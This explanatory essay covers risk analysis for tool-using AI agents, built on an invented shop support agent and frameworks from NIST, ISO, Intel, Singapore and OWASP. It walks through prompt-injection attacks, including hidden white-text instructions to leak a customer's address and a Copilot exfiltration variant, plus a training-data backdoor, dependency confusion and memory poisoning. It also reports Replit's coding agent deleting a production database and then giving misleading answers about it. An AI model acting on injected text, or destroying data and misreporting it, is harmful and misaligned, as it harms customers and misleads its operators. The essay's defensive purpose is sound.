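# Should risk analysis of an AI agent begin with what the agent can touch?

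## Agents, assets, permissions and the choice of a starting point

Risk analysis means identifying what could go wrong with a system and estimating how likely and how harmful each failure would be. Organisations have long done this for office networks and industrial controls, and they now have to do it for AI agents, which read mail, query records and move money largely unattended. An analyst can start by listing what the agent can access, consulting a published catalogue of known attacks, asking who would want to attack the agent, or drawing a diagram of the whole system. Standards bodies have recognised for more than a decade that the choice of starting point can affect the result, and they leave it to each organisation.

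### From text to action

An agent is an AI model that pursues a task by calling tools, with little or no human approval of each step. A tool is a function or service, such as a database search or a payment, that the agent can call to read or change something outside the model. The model itself produces only text. A surrounding program gives it the task and a description of each available tool, including the inputs the tool expects. When the model's output contains a tool request in the agreed format, the program runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input. The model can then request another tool, and the loop continues until it produces a final answer.

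This is why an agent's mistake differs from a chatbot's. If a chatbot wrongly states that a shop owes a customer €150, somebody still has to believe it and pay, but if an agent with a payment tool makes the same error in a tool request, the program pays. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has begun work on the controls this requires. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a NIST concept paper, states that the benefits of agents depend on organisations understanding the security properties of the agents they deploy. NIST (2026) also asked for comments on what new problems agents bring compared with other software.

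An invented deployment will serve as the example. An online shop puts an agent to work on its customers' mail, and the shop's access rules let it do six things:

1. read the support mailbox;
2. send mail from it;
3. read the customer database;
4. issue refunds of up to €200;
5. read the internal wiki;
6. fetch any web page.

A customer writes that a lamp arrived broken. The agent reads the message, finds the order in the database, refunds €35 and sends an apology. No employee sees any of this unless the customer complains again.

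Each item on the list is a permission, meaning an action on an asset that the access rules let the agent take directly. The shop's instructions to the agent don't change its permissions. If the payment system rejects any refund above €200, the limit holds whatever text the model produces. An instruction to refund only damaged goods isn't enforced in this way, because it is only part of the text the model works from.

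An agent gets its permissions through credentials, which are passwords, keys or tokens. A token is a string of characters that a system accepts in place of a password, often for a limited time and only for certain actions. The quickest way to give an agent credentials is to let it sign in with an employee's user account. The agent then has every permission that employee has, including those nobody considered when setting the task, and nobody can tell from the logs which of the two acted. NIST objects to shared credentials because accountability depends on verifying both who is acting and what that person or service may do. A service account avoids this confusion because it belongs to a piece of software, and an administrator can set its permissions separately.

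An agent can also reach a system through a tool server, a program that offers tools to agents over a connection, commonly in a format called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The server may hold its own credentials for the system behind it. The shop's agent could then read the customer database without holding the database password, and a search for the agent's own passwords would miss the connection. In *NIST AI agent identity standards are redefining enterprise governance*, the industry group NHIMG advises security teams to treat each agent as a separate identity and to catalogue the service accounts, tokens and application permissions behind it. An agent's inventory is the written list of its assets, permissions and credentials, with what each allows.

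### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that someone places in an agent's input so that the agent treats it as an instruction. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining prompt injection*, traces the attack to the form of that input and concludes that no fix exists. The model receives a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments in which models process text, and nothing in the sequence marks any part as the developer's instructions. For the support agent, the shop's instructions, a stranger's complaint and the contents of a web page are all part of the same sequence.

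The attacker does not need direct access to the agent. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) describes the indirect form, in which the instructions are in content that the agent retrieves, such as a document, a support ticket, a web page or the result of a tool call. The first and last permissions on the shop's list therefore also give attackers a way to reach the agent. Anyone who can send an email or publish a page that the agent fetches can write into its input.

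Suppose an AI support agent receives a complaint about a late parcel. Below the complaint, the sender has added an instruction, in white text on a white background, to look up a named customer and include her home address in the reply. If the injection works, the agent reads the message, queries the database and sends the reply, all within its permissions. The attacker hasn't stolen a password or broken into a server, and the log contains three routine calls.

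This can succeed against a real shop, but it is harder to say how often it would. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security* that four research teams had broken AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July. Their targets included Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent. In August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools for such attacks. Neither report gives a success rate for attacks on one company's mailbox. More training against attacks is not a sure remedy. According to Zorz (2026) in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and the many attacks found by a red team (testers who attack a system on its owner's behalf) may be the same attack repeated.

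The address could also leak without an attacker. If two customers share a surname, the agent might confuse their records and send one of them the other's details. An analysis that looks only for attacks will miss this, even though it harms the customer as much as a leak caused by an attack.

### The vocabulary of risk

Most of the terms an analyst needs are in NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (Special Publication 800-30 Revision 1, 2012). The guide predates tool-using agents by years, but its terms apply to them with little adjustment.

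NIST defines an asset as any resource that an organisation values, including its reputation. For agents, it helps to broaden the definition slightly to cover anything of value that an event could harm, and anything that helps someone reach something of value. This includes credentials such as a database token, which is valuable only because it gives access to the database. The shop's assets therefore include its money, its customers' records, the token for the payment system, and the support address, which customers have learned to trust.

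The agent's reach is everything it can affect, whether directly through its permissions or through what those permissions lead to. It is usually wider than the list of permissions suggests. An agent that can send mail from the support address could persuade a warehouse worker to send out a second parcel, even though it has no permissions over the warehouse. Fetching a web page can disclose data as well as read it, because the request goes to someone else's server and the web address can contain a customer's name.

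A threat is an event or circumstance that could harm an asset, whether by attack or by accident. NIST distinguishes the threat event (what happens) from the threat source (who or what causes it), and one event can have many sources. In NIST's example, a server could go offline because of an outside attack, a malicious administrator, an honest administrator's error, a hardware fault or a power cut. At the shop, a fraudster's injected text or a misread order number could cause the same event, a refund to the wrong person.

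A vulnerability is a weakness that a threat source can exploit. *Threat Modeling* (Meier, Mackman and colleagues, 2003), a chapter of Microsoft's guidance for web developers, explains the terms with a house. The jewellery is the asset, the burglar is the attacker and an open door is the vulnerability, and the remedy is to shut and lock the door. The comparison doesn't quite fit the support agent, whose mailbox has to stay open to strangers because its job is to answer them. Its weakness lies in what can happen once their text is inside.

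Risk combines impact, which is how much harm an event would do, with likelihood, which is how probable it is. NIST builds likelihood from two estimates: the chance that the event begins within a stated period, and the chance that it then leads to harm. For an attack, the first estimate depends on the adversary's intent, capability and choice of targets. For accidents, analysts turn to past records. NIST prescribes no formula for combining the parts, but the simplest numerical version is a product:

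expected yearly loss = attempts per year × share that succeed × loss per success

With invented figures of 50 attempts a year to extract a false refund, a 4% success rate and the full €200 lost per success, the shop would expect to lose €400 a year. Only the €200 comes from the list of permissions, and it caps a single refund without limiting the year's total. A trick that works a hundred times would cost the shop €20,000. NIST notes more generally that the worst case for one event may stop being an upper bound when the same risk materialises repeatedly.

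### NIST's three starting points

Section 2.3.3 of the guide deals with where an assessment begins. NIST distinguishes three orientations, and the support agent shows how each would run.

A threat-oriented analysis begins with threat sources and threat events. The analyst develops these into scenarios and looks for the vulnerabilities that would let each one happen. For attacks, the analyst infers the impact from what the adversary wants. At the shop, the analysis might start with people who collect refunds for goods they never bought. They write to the mailbox with a false complaint and injected text, they succeed because no human approves small refunds, and the shop loses money.

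Analysts who take the asset/impact orientation start with the consequences they most want to avoid and the organisation's critical assets. They then ask which events could lead to those consequences, or who might try to cause them. Here they could start with "customer records leak" and then list the injected mail, the confusion between two customers and the theft of the database token as possible causes.

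The vulnerability-oriented analyst begins with known weaknesses or with what NIST calls predisposing conditions, which are existing circumstances that make harm more or less likely, such as a site's location on a flood plain. The analyst then looks for events that could exploit them and for the consequences. For the support agent, an obvious first weakness to list is that the model may act on instructions in retrieved text.

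All three orientations consider the same risk factors and involve the same activities, but in a different order. NIST warns that a difference in starting point can "potentially bias the results, causing some risks not to be identified". It recommends identifying risks from a second orientation as well, for instance by adding an asset/impact analysis to a threat-oriented one.

NIST does not explain why the order should matter, but its descriptions suggest that it matters because each step works on the output of the one before. If the shop's analyst starts with refund fraudsters and infers the impact from their intentions, the analysis will cover lost money but miss the mix-up between two customers with the same surname, which nobody intended. NIST does count human error among threat sources, so a thorough threat-oriented analysis would include the mix-up, but a hurried one might not. An analyst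 who starts with what the shop values will list the customer records but may well miss the support address, which a criminal might want to use to send convincing mail to people who have never shopped there. With unlimited time, either analyst could repeat the steps and fill the gaps, but most stop when the list looks long enough.

NIST cites no study in support of the warning, so how far to trust it depends on experiments in which analysts worked from different starting points. Under the guide, an organisation may choose an orientation based on the information it has, what it cares about most, or the tools it owns. Later writers have kept the scheme and added reasons to prefer one orientation or another. *Security Risk Assessment in Internet of Things Systems* (2018) says that the asset-oriented approach keeps attention on critical assets "rather than ephemeral threats", and that the threat-oriented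 approach fits current threats better.

### Events and assets in ISO/IEC 27005

The fourth edition of ISO/IEC 27005, the main international guidance on the subject, contrasts two ways of identifying risks, one event-based and one asset-based (ISO, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*, 2022). An earlier edition relied on a single method, which identified assets, threats and vulnerabilities. According to the standards portal StandICT.eu, ISO/IEC 27001, the companion standard that sets the formal requirements, had by then stopped requiring that method.

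PECB's *ISO/IEC 27005:2022*, a summary from a certification body, describes the event-based approach as a high-level assessment of the sources of risk and how they affect interested parties, used to establish the consequences of a scenario and their severity. In the more detailed asset-based approach, analysts identify particular assets with their threats and vulnerabilities, estimate how likely a scenario is and choose specific remedies. The compliance company Drata stresses that the two approaches complement each other. Its *Understanding the Differences Between ISO 27005:2018 and ISO 27005:2022* gives the example of a criminal who uses a stolen password to reach personal data. The event-based approach examines what the breach would mean for the people and organisations concerned, while the asset-based approach traces the criminal's path from the password through a series of connected systems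 to the data.

NIST and ISO both name an approach after assets, but they include different things in it. NIST puts impacts and assets together in one orientation. In PECB's account of the ISO standard, consequences and their severity belong to the event-based approach, while the asset-based approach supplies the likelihood. ISO's two approaches differ largely in level of detail, with one view for managers and one for engineers, whereas NIST's three orientations differ in what the analyst writes down first. Advice to "take the asset-based approach" can therefore mean two rather different pieces of work, and NIST's version is more useful for choosing a starting point.

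### Four starting points for an agent

NIST's scheme needs two changes when applied to agents. The first is to split the threat orientation, which puts threat sources and threat events in one starting point although they call for different knowledge. An analyst can find known kinds of events in a threat catalogue, a published checklist of attacks or failures that is the same for every shop. Likely attackers differ between organisations, so the analyst has to work out who might target this particular refund desk. A catalogue can also include accidents, which an analysis that begins with attackers leaves out unless someone adds them later.

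The second change is to add a model of the whole system as a starting point. NIST mentions graph-based techniques, which trace how one event leads to another, as a refinement that an analyst can apply to any of the three orientations. With agents, there is a case for starting with the connections, because the leak in the example required access to the mailbox, the database and outgoing mail together, and none of those three permissions looks alarming alone.

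NIST's vulnerability orientation then adds little as a separate starting point. Known weaknesses usually appear in the catalogues, and analysts can find those specific to one deployment by studying how its parts connect. That leaves four kinds of analysis: asset-centric, which starts from assets and permissions; threat-centric, from a threat catalogue; attacker-centric, from the likely attackers; and system-centric, from a model of the system.

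In practice the four overlap. Threat modelling, the structured search for what could go wrong with a system and what to do about it, often draws on all of them, as the Microsoft chapter of 2003, long since retired, does. Meier and colleagues have the team identify its assets, draw the architecture and break it down into data flows and entry points. The team then looks for threats by considering an attacker's goals and, optionally, a ready-made list. The order still affects the result, because the team draws its trust boundaries, the lines at which the system has to check incoming data, around the assets from the first step. An asset that nobody listed gets no boundary until the team returns to the list. Meier and colleagues do tell the team to return to it, since they hold that no single pass can find every threat.

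## The case for starting from assets and permissions

An organisation grants its agent's permissions itself, so it can know them before it knows what will go wrong. The shop can write down its agent's six permissions on the day it sets the agent up. Each is an access rule in some system, so an employee can check the list against those systems without knowing about prompt injection. A threat catalogue, by contrast, contains only what somebody has already discovered, and a list of likely attackers depends on guesses about what strangers want.

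### One list for several causes

The same list can be used to analyse attacks, honest errors and misbehaviour by the model. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026), a paper on controlling which tools an agent may use, has a single list of assets that includes the data an agent can reach through read tools, the effects of creating, exporting or deleting something, and the capacity of the people who review the agent's requests. Its list of adversaries and failure sources includes attackers, a model that picks the wrong tool and an operator who grants too much access. At the shop, the entry "read the customer database" covers both the injected instruction to reveal an address and the mix-up between two customers with the same surname. It would also cover a model pursuing its own aim. The analyst can ask what each could lead to, given that permission, before deciding which is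 most likely.

*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) goes further and treats excessive permissions as the root cause of risk. It assumes that agents are "benign but fallible" and that the systems behind their tools work as designed, so the risk comes from agents having more authority than their tasks need. It concedes that this authority is hard to reduce without breaking the agent. Its assumptions exclude a bug in the payment system and a model that works against its operator, but a list of permissions would be just as useful for studying either.

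Limits on permissions also spare the analyst from predicting the model's behaviour. If the shop caps total refunds at €500 a day, as well as capping each refund, the agent can't pay out more than that in a day, whether the cause is a fraudster, a misread order number or a trick that nobody has invented yet. The analyst doesn't need to know the model's error rate. To estimate that rate, the shop would have to test the model on the messages it is likely to receive, including hostile ones, and test it again whenever the supplier changed the model. The argument is weaker where harm is hard to measure in units. The shop can cap the number of emails the agent sends, but a single email can reveal a customer's home address.

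### Earlier asset-centric methods

Analysts started from assets long before they analysed AI agents. In 1999 the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University published the framework behind OCTAVE (Operationally Critical Threat, Asset, and Vulnerability Evaluation), a method it developed to help the US Department of Defense meet legal requirements on the privacy of health records. *Introducing OCTAVE Allegro* (Caralli, Stevens and colleagues, 2007) describes the method. A team from across the organisation lists the information assets, picks the most critical ones, writes down what security each needs and identifies threats to them. The team examines the computers and networks only after these steps.

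OCTAVE Allegro, the shorter version that Caralli and colleagues introduced, begins with criteria for measuring harm. The team then profiles each critical asset, records every place that stores, transports or processes it, and looks for threats in those places. Recording these places suits agents well because an agent adds new ones. Before the shop had an agent, its customer records were in the database and on employees' screens. Now they also pass through the model's input, may stay in the agent's logs, and can leave in emails the agent sends.

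Trike, a security audit framework from 2005, comes closer to a list of permissions. *Threat Modeling: A Summary of Available Methods* (Shevchenko, Chick and colleagues, 2018) describes its central table, which has a row for each actor and a column for each asset. In each cell, the analyst marks each of four actions (creating, reading, updating and deleting) as allowed, disallowed or allowed under certain rules. For the support agent, the shop would mark reading customer records as allowed and the other three actions on them as disallowed. It would mark creating refunds as allowed under a rule, the €200 cap. Analysts draw the system's data flows after filling in the table.

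### Intel's asset types and capabilities

*Threat Modeling for AI*, by Intel researchers Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025), adapts the approach to AI systems and sorts their assets into eight types. The right-hand column lists the shop's equivalents.

| Asset type | What it covers | At the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Everything the model processes, including earlier conversation, tool descriptions and tool results | A customer's email; a record from the database |
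| Outputs | Responses, error messages and tool requests | An apology; a request to refund €35 |
| Output details or explanations | Information on why the model produced an output, such as a confidence score | The agent's stated reason for a refund |
| Dataset | Data for training, validation or retrieval | Wiki pages, if the agent searches them for answers |
| Model parameters | The model's learned weights, their updates, and the values it computes while running | The supplier's model |
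| Validation or monitoring criteria | The standards for checking the model | A rule that flags unusual refunds |
| Validation or monitoring results | What the checks find | The list of flagged refunds |
| Hyperparameters | Settings for the model's design, its data and its training | The supplier's training settings |

For each asset, the analyst asks how much an adversary could see or control. Security engineers usually divide this question into confidentiality, integrity and availability, but those categories are too coarse for AI. Someone who can slip a sentence into a model's input has damaged its integrity without being able to read or rewrite the rest. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues therefore split confidentiality and integrity into four capabilities each and keep availability as one. They arrange the nine roughly from strongest to weakest:

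1. *make arbitrary changes*: alter any part of the asset;
2. *inspect*: read all of it;
3. *make limited changes*: alter only a part, or alter it under some constraint, such as having to escape notice;
4. *partially inspect*: read a part;
5. *influence*: affect it indirectly, usually through a related asset;
6. *indirectly inspect*: infer something about it, for instance from how long a computation takes;
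7. *contribute*: add data without being able to read what is there;
8. *withhold*: prevent others from using it;
9. *monitor*: observe whether and how often the system uses it.

A strong capability often includes weaker ones. An adversary who can make arbitrary changes to an asset can also read it, contribute to it and delete it, while one who can inspect it gains only the weaker forms of reading. The paper defines these implications cautiously, so that an analyst starts with too many possibilities and rules some out. However, a capability's rank is a poor guide to its danger. *Contribute* ranks near the bottom, but it is all that prompt injection requires, and the paper singles it out as especially damaging for AI.

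An adversary's capability over one component usually amounts to a weaker capability over the whole. Suppose a company assembles a training dataset from two sources, and an adversary controls one of them. Because people inspect the data, the adversary can make only limited changes to that source, and they can't see the other, which amounts to *contribute* over the full dataset. Similarly, a person who emails the shop controls every word of the email but can't read the shop's instructions to the agent, so they can only *contribute* to the agent's whole input.

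Access to one asset can also give influence over another that depends on it. Someone who sends input to a model gains some influence over its output, which for an agent includes tool requests. If a second agent reads that output, the sender can influence that agent too. An adversary can also use a weak capability to gain a stronger one. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues give the example of someone who reconstructs a model's design by timing its computations.

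### Matching threats to the system

The method has two phases. In the first, the security team maps the "adversary footprint", which is every capability that an adversary could gain over every asset. The team goes through the stages of the system's life, such as data collection, training and deployment, and asks what each known vulnerability would give an adversary. It can't do this for a component from outside, such as a model it buys, so it writes down what an adversary might already have done to the component. It justifies that assumption with the supplier's reputation, records of the component's origin or the outside scrutiny the component has had.

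The second phase needs a knowledge base that lists, for each attack, the assets involved and the minimum capability the attacker needs over each. One of the paper's entries is a backdoor attack on a filter that screens out offensive advertisements. The attacker adds a faint pattern to some of the harmless images the filter learns from, and later puts the same pattern on an offensive advertisement, which the filter then lets through. The attacker needs both the *contribute* capability over the training data and the *make limited changes* capability over the images the filter checks.

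Let F be the footprint and R(t) the requirements of threat t. Both are sets of pairs (a, c), in which a is an asset and c a capability. The matching rule is then:

t is in scope ⇔ for every (a, c) in R(t), there is some (a, c′) in F such that c′ = c or c′ implies c

A threat is in scope if and only if each of its requirements is met by some capability that an adversary could gain. A defender can therefore rule out a threat by blocking every way of meeting just one of its requirements. For the backdoor, the paper lists four ways of tampering with the training data, any one of which is sufficient.

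When a system has several kinds of adversary, the shop would have to apply the rule to each one separately. If it pooled their capabilities, it might combine a stranger's ability to send mail with a database administrator's ability to read records, and report an attack that neither could carry out alone. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues advise teams to record what each adversary could gain. If the shop feared collusion, it would also need to add a joint footprint.

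The main attraction of separating the phases is that the team can reuse its work. The paper contrasts its method with using ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems from the research organisation MITRE. With ATLAS, an analyst takes one attack at a time and searches the product for weaknesses that would allow each step. Ten agents and fifty attacks would require 500 studies. Under the Intel method, the team maps ten footprints and breaks down fifty attacks, and software makes the 500 comparisons. The authors have built a program for this but publish no measurements of its accuracy. When a new attack appears, the team breaks it down once and the program compares it with all ten footprints.

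That arithmetic somewhat overstates the work the catalogue requires, because an analyst who has studied a product for one attack will remember much of it for the next. The saving also depends on the new attack using assets the team has already listed. If criminals start hiding instructions in photographs of broken lamps, the shop needs no new footprint, since customers' attachments are already part of the agent's input. But if they attack through a tool server's descriptions of its tools, and nobody has listed those descriptions, the team has to return to the first phase.

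### A stolen address

The authors illustrate the idea of requirements with the theft of encrypted personal data, for which a thief must be able to inspect both the data and the key. They leave out how the thief gets the data out of the building, so to speak. For the support agent, that step can't be left out, because the agent itself would deliver the data. The theft of a customer's home address by an injected email has three requirements:

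| Asset | Minimum capability | How a stranger could gain it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's input | Contribute | By sending an email |
| The agent's tool requests | Influence | Through the input, which now contains the stranger's text |
| The customer's record | Partially inspect | Through a reply, since the agent may read any record and write to any address |

The footprint meets all three, so the threat is in scope. Nothing in the access rules would stop the injection, though it may not work on a given day.

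The shop can do little about the first requirement without closing its mailbox, and only the model's training prevents the second. The third depends on permissions. If the shop changes the database tool to return only the record belonging to the address that sent the email, a stranger writing from their own account can't obtain another customer's record, even if the injected text completely deceives the model. The same change prevents most mix-ups between customers who share a surname, which can happen without any attack.

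A stranger could still forge the customer's email address. The reply would go to the real customer, but the injected text could tell the agent to fetch a web page and put the home address in the link. The shop would also have to verify senders or restrict which pages the agent can fetch. Someone can find both the forged sender and the link by tracing the record from the database to the outside world.

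### The Rust coding assistant

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues apply their method to two systems. One is a company search tool, which finds relevant internal documents and adds them to a model's input. They conclude that the tool's database and documents are well protected and that its weak point is the filter on the model's inputs and outputs, which clever wording might get past. They recommend concentrating on the filter.

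The other is an agent that writes, tests and improves Rust programs. It can edit a project's files, run commands in Cargo (Rust's build tool), control a debugger and commit finished code. Its assets include the user's code, the environment where it runs commands, and possibly credentials for a company's private collection of software packages.

The paper describes an attack called dependency confusion. An attacker learns the name of one of the company's private packages and publishes a malicious package under the same name in the public collection. The attacker then gets the agent to use the package through a prompt that names it. The agent adds the name to the project's configuration file without specifying the private collection. When the agent builds the project, Cargo downloads the malicious package from the public collection and runs the attacker's code with the same privileges as the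 rest of the project.

The attack requires write access to the configuration file and the ability to start a build, both of which the agent's permissions normally include. It also requires some influence over the code the model writes and knowledge of how the company set up its private packages. The authors' suggested remedies include a version of Cargo that always uses the private collection, which works whatever the model writes, and human approval for any change to a project's packages. The authors also outline an attack in which a crafted program leads the debugger to reveal passwords or encryption keys from memory.

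As with the leaked address, the danger comes from combining permissions that are routine on their own, here editing a configuration file and building a program. The case is weaker evidence that the asset list revealed the danger, because the paper starts with a named attack and breaks it down into requirements, which an analyst with a threat catalogue could also have done. The paper claims that traditional analysis would concentrate on the environment that runs the commands, but its authors had nobody analyse the assistant that way. It also reports no attempt to carry out the attack.

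The assistant's assets also fit the method's scheme badly. Project code, command environments and credentials aren't among the eight types, which mostly describe parts of an AI system. Several requirements are for plain read, write or execute access and don't refer to the nine capabilities. This mismatch matters because the program can match a threat to a footprint only if both use the same terms. A knowledge base that describes attacks on "inputs" and "model parameters" won't match a footprint that lists "refunds" and "customer records".

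For an agent, the analyst has to add asset types for the things it can touch. *SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, has a more suitable list:

- sensitive data that the agent can access;
- credentials that it holds;
- the machines and cloud services it runs on, which an attacker could damage or run up bills on;
- the integrity of the agent's own behaviour.

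A more basic difficulty is that the second phase finds nothing without a knowledge base, and the Intel researchers were still building theirs when they wrote. A team can identify some threats directly from the footprint, such as a stranger inspecting the customer records, without consulting a catalogue. But it needs another source for threats with several steps, such as dependency confusion. This partly supports the objection by Adam Shostack, a well-known writer on threat modelling, that lists of assets don't by themselves lead to threats. A team can still list permissions before it knows of any attack, but that is only the first half of the work.

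The matching rule also covers only what an adversary could gain, so it misses the accidental mix-up between customers unless the analyst adds the agent's own errors as another source of harm. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues describe working up from assets and working down from attacks as complementary, and expect defenders to benefit most from using both.

### Singapore's frameworks

Singapore's government puts an agent's access near the start of its advice to organisations, a framework that digital minister Josephine Teo launched in Davos in January 2026. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes the framework as the first to include a comprehensive guide for businesses deploying agents. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wrote it and revised it in May after comments from more than 60 companies.

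IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes an agent's action-space (what its tools and permissions let it do) from its autonomy (how far it decides for itself how to proceed). IMDA lists five factors that affect the severity of harm. Four concern access and action: whether the agent can see sensitive data, whether it can use external systems, how wide its range of actions is, including whether it can write as well as read, and whether its actions can be undone. The fifth is the field in which the agent works. IMDA lists separate factors for the likelihood of harm, including the agent's autonomy and the complexity of the task.

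IMDA advises organisations to give an agent only the tools and data its task needs, and to prefer access rules to prompt instructions. It also says that threat modelling makes the assessment more rigorous, and recommends tracing how untrusted data can move through the system. Such tracing would catch the forged sender at the shop.

One of the framework's case studies shows how a company can turn such questions into permissions. Dayos, which sells automation software, built an agent to handle its internal IT requests. Before deploying it, Dayos scored each type of request on how severe a mistake would be, how likely it was that the mistake could be undone, and how feasible human review was. The agent now handles 60% of requests without an engineer, mostly simple ones such as password resets, and a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks. Another 30% require an engineer's approval before the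 agent acts, and it doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. IMDA reports what Dayos saved in licence fees but gives no error rates, so it's unclear whether this approach prevented any harm.

The *Agentic Risk & Capability Framework* from GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency, is more detailed. It separates baseline risks, which apply to every agent, from risks that come with a particular capability. Here a capability is something the agent can do, whereas in the Intel paper it is something an adversary can do to an asset. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) lists 13 capabilities, from planning and running code to making payments and sending official messages without human oversight.

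They analyse capabilities rather than tools because many tools do the same job and a single tool may do several. Rules for each tool would soon be out of date. They also argue that people without technical training can easily understand a risk that comes from an action. For each capability, an analyst considers whether the agent could make a mistake, an outsider could manipulate it, or a tool could break. One list therefore covers several causes, in a form that a large organisation can use.

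Khoo and colleagues apply the framework to two hypothetical agents. A research assistant that searches the web has 38 applicable risks, of which 10 remain after scoring. A coding agent for people who can't program has 48, of which 25 remain. They say the coding agent has twice as many capability risks as the research assistant. If so, the two agents share about 28 baseline risks, and most of each initial list doesn't depend on what that particular agent can do.

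The broad categories also hide differences that an inventory would record. The shop's refunds count as "business transactions" whether the cap is €200 or €20,000, and reading the wiki falls under the same heading as reading the customer database. An analyst can correct for this when judging the harm, but only if they know the difference exists. Khoo and colleagues also suggest keeping only those risks that research or real cases support. This keeps the list manageable but makes it depend on known failures, much as a threat catalogue does. They leave it to later work to test whether the listed risks and remedies are the right ones.

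In practice, Khoo and colleagues want developers to declare an agent's capabilities, relevant risks and safeguards on a simple form, which a central team then checks. IMDA asks for a central catalogue of agent identities and their permissions. Each agent should have its own identity, a person, department or supervising agent accountable for it, and a record of whether it acts independently or for a particular user. Its permissions should be narrow, expire after a set time or session, and never exceed those of the person who granted them. Combined with IMDA's questions about access, this gives the shop an inventory like the following for two of its agent's six permissions:

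| Field | Issue refunds | Send mail |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The agent's own service account | The agent's own service account |
| Accountable | Head of customer service | Head of customer service |
| Acts for | The shop | The shop |
| External system | Payment provider | Any recipient's mail server |
| Read or write | Write | Write |
| Sensitive data | Order and payment reference | Anything in the agent's input |
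| Limit | €200 per refund | None |
| Reversible | Only if the customer returns the money | No |
| Expires | Never | Never |

The table shows that the agent's permission to send mail has no limit and that a mistake can't be undone. Before filling it in, most people at the shop would probably have called refunds riskier than mail, because refunds involve money. The shop could narrow the mail permission the same afternoon by letting the agent reply only to the address each message came from.

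## The case for starting from a catalogue of known threats

An employee who fills in an inventory of what an agent can touch has to imagine what an attacker might do with each item, such as an unlimited permission to send mail. Most employees lack the experience to do this, and a threat catalogue helps by listing threats that are already known.

Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, describes a variant of EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant. An attacker emails someone at a company and hides an instruction in the message. When the recipient asks Copilot to summarise the thread, Copilot reads the hidden text, gathers the earlier emails and attachments, and sends them out of the company using the recipient's permissions. The recipient never clicks on anything. A small company would be unlikely to anticipate this attack on its own, but it can learn about the threat from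 a free list, whose first entry the attack illustrates.

### STRIDE's six categories

STRIDE, which Microsoft developed for ordinary software, takes its name from the initials of its six categories. An analyst goes through the parts of a system and considers each category in turn. At the shop:

- *spoofing*: a stranger writes from a customer's forged address;
- *tampering*: someone alters a wiki page that the agent reads;
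- *repudiation*: a customer denies receiving a refund, and the logs can't settle the matter;
- *information disclosure*: the agent reveals a home address;
- *denial of service*: a flood of long emails keeps the agent from answering real customers;
- *elevation of privilege*: a person who may only send mail gets the agent to search the customer database for them.

Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, considers STRIDE a good starting point but too narrow for AI because it leaves out poisoned training data, inputs crafted to fool a model, and the unpredictable behaviour of agents. The first complaint seems overstated, since poisoning data is a form of tampering. But an analyst who reads the word "tampering" won't be reminded to ask whether the agent has a memory. STRIDE is short enough to memorise because it leaves such details to the analyst, so it contains less accumulated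 experience than the newer catalogues.

### OWASP's ten entries

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a nonprofit community that publishes free security guidance. In December 2025 it released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026. Hundreds of people contributed, and a review board with members from NIST, the Alan Turing Institute, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business oversaw the work. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* gives a short definition of each entry. In plainer words, they are:

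1. *Agent goal hijack*: planted text changes what the agent is trying to do.
2. *Tool misuse and exploitation*: the agent uses a legitimate tool harmfully, perhaps because of an ambiguous instruction or a doctored tool result.
3. *Identity and privilege abuse*: someone exploits authority that the agent has inherited or that others have delegated to it.
4. *Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities*: a tool, plugin or other outside component is malicious, or becomes so through an update.
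5. *Unexpected code execution*: the agent writes or starts code that does something its owner never intended.
6. *Memory and context poisoning*: false material in the agent's stored information skews its later decisions.
7. *Insecure inter-agent communication*: an attacker forges, intercepts or alters messages between agents.
8. *Cascading failures*: one fault spreads through connected agents and tools.
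9. *Human–agent trust exploitation*: someone uses people's trust in the agent to obtain a harmful approval or sensitive information.
10. *Rogue agents*: an agent drifts from its purpose, or an attacker takes it over, and it does harm beyond its intended role.

Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, insist that these risks aren't theoretical, and they name an incident or exploit for six of the ten. For rogue agents, they cite Replit's coding agent, which deleted a production database and then gave misleading answers about it. They name no case for the other four, which are identity abuse, communication between agents, cascading failures and misplaced human trust, so a reader of the launch statement has to rely more on the contributors' judgement there.

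The list also gives a shop, its suppliers and its auditors common names for threats, though people can still apply them differently. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a longer catalogue of 17 threats from the same month, lists two incidents under supply chain attacks: the Replit deletion and a destructive instruction that an attacker slipped into Amazon's Q coding assistant. The launch statement instead uses the Amazon incident to illustrate tool misuse. Two companies counting the same incidents by category could therefore report different totals.

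None of the ten entries clearly covers the shop's mix-up between two customers with the same surname. The mix-up fits better in OWASP's separate list for language models, which has entries for disclosing sensitive information and for misinformation. An analyst who used only the agentic list could easily miss this risk.

The longer catalogue may be easier for a beginner to use, because OWASP groups its threats under six questions: whether the agent plans its own steps, relies on stored memory, acts through tools, depends on authentication, needs people, or works with other agents. If the answer to a question is no, the analyst can skip that group. The shop's agent works alone, so the analyst can skip the three threats in the last group. The questions about memory and people take more work to answer.

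### Poisoned memory

Memory isn't among the agent's six permissions, so the analyst has to ask the software's supplier about it. Suppose the supplier replies that the agent saves a short summary of every case it closes and retrieves similar summaries when a new complaint arrives. Nobody at the shop had thought of this as access, because it came with the product.

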